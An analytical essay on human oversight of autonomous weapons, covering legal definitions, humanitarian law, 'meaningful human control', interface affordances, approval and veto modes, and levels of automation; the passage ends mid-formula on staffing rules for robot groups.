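# How system affordances and control architectures determine risk in autonomous weapons

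## Autonomous weapons and what human oversight of them means

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly in defence and mostly against objects. Examples include guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, interceptors that destroy incoming rockets and, on a broad reading of the term, landmines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, found in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that current practice is fairly restrained, apart from mines. Militaries typically aim these weapons at missiles, radars and warships, usually keep them away from civilians, and almost always have an operator watching who can step in. But the ICRC also sees those limits loosening as armed forces use artificial intelligence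 in targeting, develop swarms, and buy loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. A person's ability to oversee these weapons matters more as their use spreads beyond empty sea and fixed defences.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most widely used definition comes from the US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means applying force to it. Selecting one means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The Department reads "specific group" narrowly, to mean one particular formation of tanks, for example, rather than any tanks of a particular model. So an officer who sends a missile against the column on a certain road has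 selected the target, and the weapon is only "semi-autonomous", even if software handles the tracking, timing and final homing. If the officer instead sends a weapon to destroy any tank of a given model in a given valley, the weapon is autonomous, because the officer has only described the target and the weapon selects it.

The Department counts a weapon as autonomous even if its operator can intervene and end an engagement, because the weapon needs no further input to fire. It calls these weapons "operator-supervised".

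On 4 September 2026, a United Nations group of government experts, meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted by consensus a report that characterises *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. Nearly 130 countries backed it, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes and analyses the wording, which describes weapons and technological components "operating together" that are capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This is close to the American wording. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), also included the point that a system stays within the characterisation even when a human operator has set the parameters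 of its targets.

Sari mainly worries about the words "operating together". Previous drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded, for example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The adopted phrase is looser, so in a network where one sensor detects an object, another node checks it and a third launches the missile, the set of machines that makes up "the weapon" may differ from one attack to the next. The chair of the talks maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. If Sari is right, though, the wording also affects oversight, because it is hard to say who oversees a weapon whose parts nobody can list in advance.

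The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons because, once a soldier has armed one, it explodes without further human action when something heavy enough presses on it. The pressure plate is a sensor, and a weight above some threshold is the mine's target profile, meaning the set of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, write more cautiously that landmines "arguably" satisfy the American definition. Some caution is reasonable, since one may doubt that a pressure plate "identifies" anything, and the Pentagon expressly excludes mines from the scope of its directive, whether or not they meet its definition.

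Missile interceptors fit the American definition more easily. Amoroso and Tamburrini list Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, both defences against incoming projectiles, among the systems it covers. Whether interceptors fit the UN text is less clear, because it refers to loss of life and an interceptor's target is a rocket. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reply that the text requires only that a system be *capable* of engaging a target with fatal results, and that debris from a destroyed rocket can fall on a town. They argue that a definition this broad is not useful, and note that combat dogs would also meet the American definition.

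The narrow definition has fared worse. For some years the British Ministry of Defence used "autonomous" only for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". No existing machine can do that, as Amoroso and Tamburrini observe, so the definition covered only hypothetical future systems. A House of Lords committee called it "out of step" with international usage, and the ministry has since softened it. The American definitions are not settled either. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's terms need an update.

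Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the American wording as a necessary but not sufficient condition. It identifies weapons that deserve scrutiny but doesn't distinguish the worrying ones from the rest. Iron Dome meets it, yet few people object to that system. The Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition, also meets it, and can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy, while civilians may enter and leave that area. Both weapons are autonomous in the same sense, but they differ in what they attack, where, for how long, and what anyone can do to intervene while they operate.

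### One attack, step by step

A hypothetical attack shows where a person may or may not be involved. A commander sends an armed drone to destroy an enemy missile launcher hidden somewhere in a farming district.

1. Detect: the drone's infrared camera registers a warm object at the edge of a field.
2. Identify: software, or an analyst watching the video, compares the object's shape and heat with those of known vehicles and classes it as a launcher and not a grain truck.
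3. Select: two other objects nearby also look like launchers, and one of the three becomes the target.
4. Approve: someone with the authority to do so consents to the use of force against that object.
5. Fire: the drone releases its missile, which steers itself to the target.
6. Assess: people or sensors examine the damage, establish what the missile hit, and determine whether a second strike is necessary.

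Machines can do much of the work of targeting without the weapon becoming autonomous. According to the Pentagon, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones already selected, time the shot and guide the munition, provided that an operator still decides which targets to engage.

An autonomous weapon carries out every step from detection to firing without a break. The commander approves its strikes in advance, when activating it, by consenting to attacks on a *type* of object within some area and period. At that point, nobody knows which specific objects the weapon will find. Designers may or may not add a second human decision later, either by making the weapon wait for consent or by giving a person some time to stop it.

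The same steps separate autonomous weapons from decision support systems, which are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not fire. The ICRC distinguishes the two in both its legal analysis and its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. The same software can be used in either. If a program that recognises launchers sends its result to an officer's screen, and the officer studies it and orders a strike, the program is decision support. If the program is connected directly to the missile, it becomes part of an autonomous weapon. The distinction is sound but depends entirely on the officer, because one who passes on every recommendation unread makes little more than a formal decision.

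### The legal duties that oversight serves

Oversight matters legally because international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who attacks. *Distinction* obliges attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians, civilian objects or fighters who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions* oblige those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it proves unlawful.

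People are responsible for all three. A machine can measure the heat of an engine, but in the ICRC's view humans must determine whether the vehicle is a lawful target, and they remain answerable for that decision. The user of an autonomous weapon therefore has to judge a strike without knowing what it will hit, or exactly when and where. The ICRC says that before activating the weapon, the user must judge every strike it might carry out over the whole area and time it is active. It therefore treats the attack as starting at activation, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this.

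How hard it is to tell lawful targets from protected people and objects depends on the target. A missile launcher remains a military object over time. A civilian truck is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, and a similar truck may be carrying a family out of the area. People are harder still, because a soldier can become protected within seconds by being wounded or surrendering, and a sensor may not be able to distinguish well between a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to shoulder it. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and wants a treaty to prohibit that use. However, the essay *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the principle of distinction limits when, where and how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but cannot support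 a blanket ban on any existing or near-term ones. Even on this more permissive view, somebody has to know enough about the weapon and its surroundings to keep it within those limits.

The ICRC says users must understand what a weapon's sensors measure, what its target profile contains, and how it reacts to bad weather, malfunction or enemy deception. It describes launching a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict as "blind firing". Users have a legal duty to understand the weapon, but whether they can depends partly on how it is engineered.

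### Meaningful human control and its American rival

In 2013 Richard Moyes, who heads the British disarmament group Article 36, gave the demand for oversight its now most common name, "meaningful human control". Heather Roff, who worked on the idea with him from 2014, describes its origins in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. Moyes wanted such control over *individual attacks*, and said it had to include adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for the people who plan and carry out the attack. He specified little else. According to Roff, Moyes said privately that it was a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table.

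Amoroso and Tamburrini give three reasons for the success of "meaningful human control" with governments. Anyone can understand the concept without technical knowledge, its "constructive ambiguity" let opposed delegations use the same words, and it turned an intractable dispute over what autonomy is into a more manageable one over what people must be able to do. But even its supporters do not agree on what makes control meaningful. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to define it by assigning people three roles that no design may remove: a safeguard against the weapon's failures, someone to hold accountable, and a moral agent behind the use of force.

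The United States prefers a slightly older phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. The Department kept the phrase in its 2023 revision, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls it central to the American position at the UN. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts it among the ambiguities that the revision should have cleared up. The complaint has some force, since the directive's glossary defines "target selection" and "specific target group" but not "appropriate levels".

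Roff thinks there is no real difference between control and judgment. American military lawyers hold that the duties of distinction and proportionality bind persons, not weapons, and supporters of meaningful human control start from the same premise. Roff uses "control" to mean the processes and rules by which people authorise and delegate force before, during and after a war. Roff insists that the concept never meant physical control, with a finger on the trigger for every shot, since nobody has physical control of an arrow once it has left the bow.

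Roff is surely right about the trigger, but the user of an autonomous weapon, unlike the archer, may never see the target. If good rules and careful reviews were enough for control, a weapon could be under meaningful human control while nobody knew anything about the attack it was carrying out. The concept would then no longer include Moyes's requirement for contextual information about individual attacks. Requiring "judgment" leaves a similar gap, because a commander can exercise judgment once, at activation, and never again. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) records that the July 2026 draft of the UN report required "human judgement and control". Combining the two terms does not settle how much of either a person must have during an attack.

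Whichever phrase one prefers, one can examine how much room for oversight a particular weapon leaves, meaning how much a responsible person can in practice know, judge and change about an attack before it takes effect. This depends on law and training, and also on the weapon's design. Two aspects of the design affect it. The weapon's affordances are what it lets its users perceive and do, and its control architecture determines which person or machine makes each decision, when, and over what communication link.

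## Affordances: what a weapon lets its operators see and do

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book, for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height differs between adults and children, so an affordance depends on a person's body and abilities as well as on the thing itself. Gibson also held that affordances exist whether or not anyone notices them. A person who walks into a closed glass door, mistaking it for an open doorway, has misperceived what the door affords. The idea has a partly military origin. In an interview with Laddapong (2021), *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, the sociologist Jenny Davis traces it to Gibson's efforts to understand how pilots in the Second World War interacted with their aircraft.

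Don Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in the 1980s and came to regret how designers used it. They would draw an icon on a screen and say they had added an affordance. Norman (1999), in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, argues that any screen within reach affords touching, whether or not the computer responds, and that the icon only shows where to touch. A designer can change what a user can do without changing what the user perceives as possible, and vice versa. Norman adds that an affordance is of little use if the user cannot see it.

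Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, named two mismatches between the actions a system allows and the actions it appears to allow. An affordance is hidden if the action is possible but nothing indicates it. It is false if something indicates an action that is not possible, as when the handle of a locked door suggests pulling it open. These categories apply directly to a weapon's affordances, such as inspecting a target or calling off an attack.

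### Degrees of pressure

*Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) proposes a scale on which artefacts request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action, rather than treating an affordance as simply present or absent. An earlier version on The Society Pages grew out of a student's question about the difference between a wooden fence and a rope around a property. Both keep people off, but with different force. The verbs are metaphors, since only designers and users have intentions. "Request" and "demand" describe pressure on the user, while "encourage", "discourage" and "refuse" describe how the design responds to something the user is trying to do.

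Suppose an officer supervises an armed drone from a console. If the console will not release a missile until the officer has opened the infrared picture of the target, the design demands that the officer look at the evidence. If a message suggests opening the picture but the officer can dismiss it, the design requests this. A large abort button within reach encourages the officer to call off a doubtful attack, while an abort command three menus down discourages it. If the missile has no radio receiver, the design refuses the action, because the missile cannot receive an abort command. A design allows an action when it makes it available without encouraging or discouraging it.

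A control's position on the scale can also change during use. *Bring Buttons Back* (2026) illustrates an emergency stop button whose cover opens to signal that the system is uncertain, making the button more prominent when somebody may need it. This is a good idea, but the cover stays shut if the software makes an error with high confidence.

How strongly a design influences behavior also depends on the user. In the interview with Laddapong, Davis gives three conditions: what people know about a technology's functions, whether they have the skill to operate it, and how much social and institutional support they have in doing so. An officer may know where the abort button is and be able to press it, but never do so because the last person who did lost a promotion. An officer whose commander welcomes caution has more control in practice, even with the same design. Davis (2023) accordingly says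 that features shape a technology's effects but do not determine them.

### What the operator can do and what the machine can do

Some writing on autonomous weapons uses "affordance" in a quite different sense. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues define "system affordances" as the hardware and software specifications that determine a machine's range of possible actions. They use the concept to argue that unpredictability has bounds. A drone that carries one missile cannot fire two, however strangely its software behaves. "Action range" is a clearer name for this, because it leaves "affordance" for what people can perceive and do.

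A weapon's action range and its operator's affordances can change independently. A larger fuel tank extends a drone's action range without letting the operator see or control anything more, while a better video link improves the operator's view but doesn't change the action range. Some features can affect both. A geofence, which is a software boundary that confines a weapon to an area, reduces the action range whoever sets it, but it is an affordance for the operator only if the operator can draw or move the boundary. A boundary fixed by the manufacturer may well make the weapon safer, but it gives the operator no more control over it.

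Confusing the two senses in a rule or contract could do real damage. If a clause required a weapon to have "adequate affordances" in the sense Blanchard and colleagues use, it would apply to the machine's capabilities, and a manufacturer could satisfy it with a weapon that nobody can stop.

### The affordances that oversight needs

Operators of a remote weapon depend on its interface for nearly everything they know about the attack. Ioana Puscas's 2022 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes interfaces as the hardware and software through which operators monitor a system, adjust its settings, deactivate it or override it. To control an autonomous system, operators need the interface to convey three properties: observability (they can monitor the system's status), predictability (they can understand how it behaves)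 and directability (they can influence it). Puscas also uses a standard account of situation awareness, in which a person has to perceive what is in the area, understand what it means and project what will happen next. A commander who sees an aircraft on a display but cannot tell where it is heading lacks the last of these.

To meet these requirements, the overseer of an attack must be able to view the sensor evidence, see the system's state and plan, and set limits in advance on where, when and what the weapon may attack. The overseer must also be able to approve, veto or abort an individual attack, and to ask for more information before deciding. Approving means giving consent that the weapon needs before it can fire. Vetoing blocks an attack that the weapon will otherwise carry out, and aborting calls off an attack already under way.

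The table shows how each could be present, hidden or only apparent (what Gaver calls "false") in the drone sent to find a missile launcher in a farming district.

| Affordance | Present | Hidden | Merely apparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| View the sensor evidence | The officer sees the live infrared picture and can enlarge it. | The drone transmits the picture, but it sits behind an icon that the officer has never opened. | The picture looks live but is four minutes old. |
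| See state and plan | The display gives the drone's mode, its current target and the expected time of firing. | A small code gives the mode, and the officer never learned the codes. | The display repeats the last order sent, while the drone has moved on to something else. |
| Set limits | The officer draws a boundary, and the drone attacks nothing outside it. | The software accepts a smaller area, but only on a settings page that the manual omits. | The boundary confines the drone's flight but not its missile. |
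| Approve | The missile stays on the drone until the officer consents to an attack on that object. | The drone can wait for consent, but the factory setting is off and the crew does not know of the option. | The drone fires when a timer runs out, whether or not the officer presses "approve". |
| Veto | An alert gives the officer thirty seconds to block the attack, and the block holds. | The drone accepts a block at any time, but no alert tells the officer that an attack is coming. | The block deletes the object from a list, and the software soon detects it again as a new one. |
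| Abort | The officer can steer the missile into an empty field. | The missile accepts a diversion, but the crew believes that nobody can redirect it. | The screen reads "aborted" once the console sends the command, even if the missile never receives it. |
| Ask for more information | The officer orders another pass, and the attack waits. | The drone can make another pass, but the officer does not know the command. | The officer can order another pass, but the countdown to firing continues. |

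Gaver expected both hidden and false affordances to lead to mistakes. For weapons, the false ones seem worse. Training can fix a hidden affordance, because an officer who learns the command can then use it. A false affordance can do harm before anyone tries to use it. For example, a commander who wrongly believes that a missile can be called off may release it on weak evidence, intending to look again during its flight. Training can only teach people not to rely on the missing function.

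A system can also prompt its operator for information. Puscas describes proposals for systems that send messages equivalent to "I need input" or "I do not know". Such a prompt would be useful in the farming district if a tarpaulin covered half of the suspected launcher. But the prompt, like the cover on the stop button, depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty, so it cannot replace the officer's ability to ask for information unprompted.

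The list contains no way of undoing an attack. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures of software agents, treats limiting an action, stopping it and reversing it as one capacity used at three different times. It adds that users can undo an operation only if its design preserved whatever the reversal requires. Deaths can't be reversed, so weapons operators have to rely on limits and stops. In the incidents the paper draws on, users could easily hand over authority but had almost no way to limit it, and where a limiting control existed, it usually switched the whole capability on or off. Those incidents mostly involved civilian software, so they don't show how common the fault is in weapons.

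An on/off switch for the whole capability is a poor control even when it works. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of truck drivers whose brake assistant reacts needlessly when cars merge close in front of them. Some drivers switch the assistant off and occasionally forget to switch it back on, which raises the risk of a collision. An air-defence crew with only an off switch would face a similar problem, because they could prevent one doubtful shot only by giving up protection against everything else. The remedy proposed for trucks is a control that briefly interrupts the automation and lets either the driver or the system resume at once. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise recommends several layers of control, and an interface that makes the limits of the user's control clear. Such an interface would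 remove many of the entries in the table's last column.

A stop command also needs a defined meaning. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interrupting a software agent from taking over its task, and raises the question of whether the system abandons actions already in progress immediately or finishes the current step. If a drone has one missile in the air and another under its wing, "stop" might divert the first or only hold back the second. Identical red buttons on two consoles could differ in this way, so the officer needs to know what the button does before pressing it.

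### Borderline cases

Some controls do not fit under "present", "hidden" or "apparent". Suppose an operator can call off a loitering munition while it circles for forty minutes, but nobody can stop it during its ten-second dive at the target. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes scoring the ability to abort as zero if no way to abort exists, one half if aborting requires a channel that may be unavailable, and one if a designated operator can abort continuously. None of these scores describes the munition, because its abort function is fully available until the dive begins.

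A description of an affordance should include when it expires, if it does. Requiring an abort function that works until impact would rule out nearly every missile and shell. According to the chair's summary of UN talks in 2020, which Puscas reprints, there may always be a point after which intervention is impossible, and a requirement to be able to deactivate a weapon may exceed what states require of weapons already in service. But the timing of the other affordances matters too. If the munition's camera can distinguish a launcher from a grain truck only at close range, during the dive, then the operator has both a camera and an abort function but cannot identify the target until it is too late to abort.

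An override that needs a second officer raises a different difficulty, because neither officer can perform it alone. In Gibson's example, a postbox affords mailing a letter only to someone who can write one and who lives in a community with a postal system. Gibson's definition allows an affordance to depend on conditions outside the object. The override is therefore a real affordance for the crew, but only when both officers are on duty and can reach each other. The crew may not have it if one of them is asleep.

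Requiring two people to approve an action makes that action harder, whether it is firing or cancelling. If cancelling needs a second officer, attacks are harder to prevent, and on Davis's scale the arrangement discourages intervention even when both officers are at their posts. There may be reasons for this rule, since people can die if an interception is cancelled and the incoming missile was real. But a designer who lists "manual override" among the weapon's features without saying that it takes two officers has left out an important fact.

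The most deceptive case is a confidence score that nobody can interpret. Puscas discusses displays that would report, say, an 87% probability that an object is a legitimate target. The officer can't tell from this figure whether 87% is enough to attack or what the other 13% consists of, and might decide differently if the screen said "13% uncertain". Matthew Johnson, an expert whom Puscas interviewed, describes such a display as an "AI that mimics a relationship with the human via numbers". The officer can read the score, just as anyone can touch Norman's unresponsive screen, but the score doesn't enable the officer to judge the target, even though it appears to.

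But Puscas also cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved performance, including people's ability to take over from it. To use the figure, the officer would need to know how often objects with this score are in fact launchers. If the officer knew that trials in similar terrain and weather had found about 87 launchers among every 100 such objects, the figure would be some evidence of what the object is, though not of who is using it today. Experiments would have to test whether people trust such recommendations too much.

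### How a new machine feature can remove a human one

Because an affordance is a relation, a designer can destroy it without changing the control that the operator uses. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recounts how the Boeing 737 Max's automation kept pushing the aircraft's nose down despite the pilots' persistent efforts to override it. The pilots still had their controls, but the machine's range of actions now included a movement that worked against the pilots' inputs.

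Speed has a similar effect without any such contest. Elke Schwarz's ICRC blog post *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018) gives the example of Phalanx and SeaRAM, two naval defences that detect, evaluate and respond to a threat within seconds. Schwarz writes that once they are active, it becomes very difficult for an operator to exercise control. Even if the stop switch works, the operator may have no time to decide whether to use it. One can defend trading control for speed on a ship under missile attack, where a slower defence might fail. The trade would be much harder to justify in a weapon that hunts vehicles among farms.

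Range and endurance can also limit operators. Blanchard and colleagues note that operators are less aware of the situation and have less time to respond when weapons operate hundreds or thousands of miles from their control stations.

Reliability is a less obvious cause. Puscas describes what researchers call the automation conundrum: as engineers add automation and make it more reliable, its overseers become less likely to notice critical information and to be able to take over. The operator's abilities change even though the hardware does not. Just as Gibson's child cannot use an adult's chair, an operator who has not flown the drone manually for two years may be unable to use its manual controls. Puscas also quotes a US Army psychologist who calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

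Simplifying a display can also remove an affordance. Militaries ask for interfaces that are "readily understandable", and Puscas warns that designers may take this to mean simple. Many specialists think that a simple display of a complex system only hides the complexity from the user. If engineers replace three ambiguous infrared images with one red symbol, the officer can read the screen more easily but can no longer notice that the images were ambiguous.

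Puscas describes research on systems that check whether an operator's inputs are consistent and unaffected by stress. This safeguard might catch a panicked order to fire. But an officer who suddenly sees children beside the target will also be under stress and will contradict an earlier order. Unless designers exempt commands to stop, the check could block the intervention the officer is there to make.

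A machine can gain control without its operator losing an equal amount. Studies of reconnaissance drones found that operators wanted to "fly the camera", meaning point it at the right place, and had little interest in controlling the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Designers who automated the flying removed controls that the operators did not want and let them give more attention to looking. Similarly, in the American CODE programme, as War on the Rocks describes it, one person supervises a group of drones, usually through high-level commands such as "orbit here" or "follow this route". Whether this gives that person more or less control depends on which of the drones' actions matter. An officer who can send ten drones to a valley with one command, but cannot inspect what one of them is about to hit, has more power over the search but less oversight of the attack.

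## Control architectures: who decides, when, and over what link

An officer can have a clear picture of the target and a working abort button and still play no part in an attack, because the drone can fire before anyone has to decide anything. Whether the officer's judgment affects the outcome depends on the weapon's control architecture: who makes each decision, when they make it, what happens if nobody responds, and what link carries the decision to the weapon.

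In one design for attacking a suspected missile launcher in the farming district, software picks out an object, then an officer at a console decides whether to fire and sends the decision to the drone by satellite. If the officer doesn't answer, the drone doesn't fire. This is approval mode, in which the weapon attacks only if a person approves. If engineers change only the default, so that the drone fires when the officer doesn't answer within thirty seconds, the weapon is in veto mode, in which it attacks unless a person stops it in time. If they also remove the officer's power to stop the shot, the weapon is in unsupervised mode.

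Who decides, when, and over what link may be quite different for other decisions in the same mission. A commander may have fixed the search area the day before, while software chooses the route from minute to minute.

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) use a similar list: who is in control, of what, when and how. The list has no separate item for the default, although the default distinguishes approval from veto. People make decisions about a weapon from the first design study to the review after an attack, but they argue that no earlier decision can substitute for control at the point of use, when users can judge a specific attack in its context.

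### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on the subject sums up these answers in a single phrase about the loop, the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for consent, "on the loop" if a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if a person can do neither. In this usage, the phrases correspond to approval, veto and unsupervised mode.

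Boulanin and colleagues, however, reserve "in the loop" for remote control, in which a person directly controls target selection and firing, so the weapon isn't autonomous. They use "on the loop" for both the power to authorise an attack and the power to veto one. A government that ordered a weapon with a human on the loop could therefore receive one that waits for approval or one that attacks unless a person vetoes it, and either would fit a credible definition.

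It is also not always clear which loop people mean. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, criticise a Dutch proposal known as the "wider loop", under which commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. Such control may be adequate for a bridge that planners have studied for weeks, but it does little for targets that appear during the mission, because the planners never considered them. Under the wider-loop standard, a weapon has a human in the loop even if nobody can communicate with it after launch.

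"Out of the loop" can also describe a psychological state, in which a person has lost track of what a system is doing. *Human-Swarm Partnerships* (Steane, Oakes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 55 articles on people who work with groups of drones. It reports that operators may move between being in the loop and on it as their tasks change, and that long periods on the loop may raise the risk of drifting out of it. An officer who has watched an uneventful screen for six hours may be out of the loop in this sense even though the weapon's documents still describe a human on the loop.

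### Levels of automation

Engineers had a finer scale long before the debate about weapons began. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and distinguished ten levels of automation. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated them in 2000 in roughly this form:

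1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then carries out the suggestion.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
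9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The default changes between levels 5 and 6. From level 7 upwards, the person can no longer affect the action, and the levels differ mainly in what the person learns about it. This information still matters when a weapon has more than one missile, because an officer who learns that the first one hit a grain truck may be able to stop the second.

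Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also argued that a system can have a different level for each of four parts of its work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. No average level would meaningfully describe the drone over the farming district, which might search for and classify objects with almost no human input, propose one of them and wait for consent (level 5), and then guide its missile entirely by itself (level 10).

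*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) divides a weapon's functions into trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger themselves, and some also navigate, but people choose their targets. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun uses motion detectors to find targets by itself, but its trigger, navigation and mobility are not autonomous. Both could be described as having a human in the loop, but the sentry gun's operator decides whether to shoot at what the machine has found, rather than choosing the target.

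The middle of the scale is also the hardest to build. David Mindell, a historian of engineering whom Boulanin and colleagues quote, calls this middle level "the perfect five" and argues that keeping people usefully involved takes better technology than removing them does.

### Sharkey's levels for weapons

Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) reduced this kind of scale to five levels for weapons. Sharkey, a roboticist, chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control at the time, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. The table sets his levels beside the other schemes, though the match with the ten levels of automation is approximate.

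| Level of weapon control | Nearest levels of automation | Usual loop label | Mode | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | In | Approval | No attack |
| 2. A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | 2–3 | In | Approval | No attack |
| 3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | 4–5 | In | Approval | No attack |
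| 4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | 6 | On | Veto | Attack |
| 5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | 7–10 | Out | Unsupervised | Attack |

Level 1 is approval mode only in the broad sense that nothing happens without a person, who in this case also finds the target.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal, level 2 possibly acceptable, and everything from level 3 on unacceptable. He rejects level 3 even though the system waits for consent, because it presents one target for approval, and people tend to accept what a computer proposes and stop looking for contrary evidence (automation bias). He also objects that a level 4 weapon, which attacks by default if no one vetoes it, reverses the legal presumption in favour of protecting civilians.

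The objection to level 4 is strong, but the line between levels 2 and 3 is harder to defend. Sharkey himself warns that operators may simply take the first target in a ranked list, which amounts to approving a single proposal. An officer with ten minutes and a live picture can also deliberate better about one proposed target than an officer with twenty seconds can about six. Boulanin and colleagues treat levels 2 and 3 alike, which seems right. Both can count as remote control if the person deliberates adequately about the specific target, but both may be autonomous weapons "masquerading" as something else if the person rubber-stamps the machine's calculation. An American delegation to the UN talks, which Firlej and Taeihagh quote, likewise said that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment".

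Amoroso and Tamburrini keep the five levels but do not require the same level for every weapon. They make levels 1 and 2 the default and let states negotiate exceptions. Level 3 might suffice for military objectives that planners have already located, or where a person has confirmed that no civilians are present. Level 4 might suffice for defending occupied sites and vehicles, as Iron Dome does. They exclude level 5 altogether. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, swarming or learned decision-making, count in favour of more human control.

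However, they reworded level 4 when they adapted the scale. Sharkey's version gives the person "restricted time to veto". Theirs omits the time limit and describes a supervisor who "retains the power to override" the program's choices. A supervisor with two seconds to override fits that description as well as one with two minutes, so anyone who uses their version has to add the decision window, which is the time between the alert and the last moment when the operator can change the outcome.

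### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its use

These scales all rank the ways a person and a machine can share a decision during an attack. People also exercise control before an attack, and Boulanin and colleagues name three kinds of measures that cover both stages.

One form of control is to restrict the weapon itself: its types of target, its target profile, the area and time in which it may operate, and the effects of its munitions. The commander in the farming district might limit the drone to objects with the shape and heat of a launcher, in one valley, for forty minutes, with a single missile. A shorter mission leaves less time for the situation to change, and a smaller area makes it easier to know who is there. But a target profile consists of physical measurements, so it can't show that a truck has passed from soldiers to civilians.

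Users can also control the weapon's surroundings. Navies can declare a zone closed to civilian ships, and armies can put up fences and warning signs, as they do for anti-vehicle mines. These measures work best on ground the user holds. A commander searching for a launcher behind enemy lines cannot fence off the fields or close the roads. Boulanin and colleagues add that even where such measures succeed, users still have to judge whether the attack is lawful.

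The remaining measure is interaction during use, which means supervising the weapon and intervening when necessary. It is the only measure that depends on a communication link during the attack, since restrictions already set on the weapon and physical barriers such as fences keep working if the link fails. However, interaction lets users respond to events that nobody foresaw. The measures therefore only partly compensate for one another, and Boulanin and colleagues want users to combine them according to the situation. Where an enemy may jam the link, they call for tighter restrictions on the weapon. For weapons aimed at people, they expect human interaction to be necessary in all circumstances, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. Some weapons aimed only at objects might do without supervision in narrow circumstances, if the other two measures give the user enough certainty that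 no civilian is at risk.

### Commanding a group of weapons

Supervision becomes more complicated when one mission involves many machines. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose research Boulanin and colleagues summarise, proposed a staffing rule for robots:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

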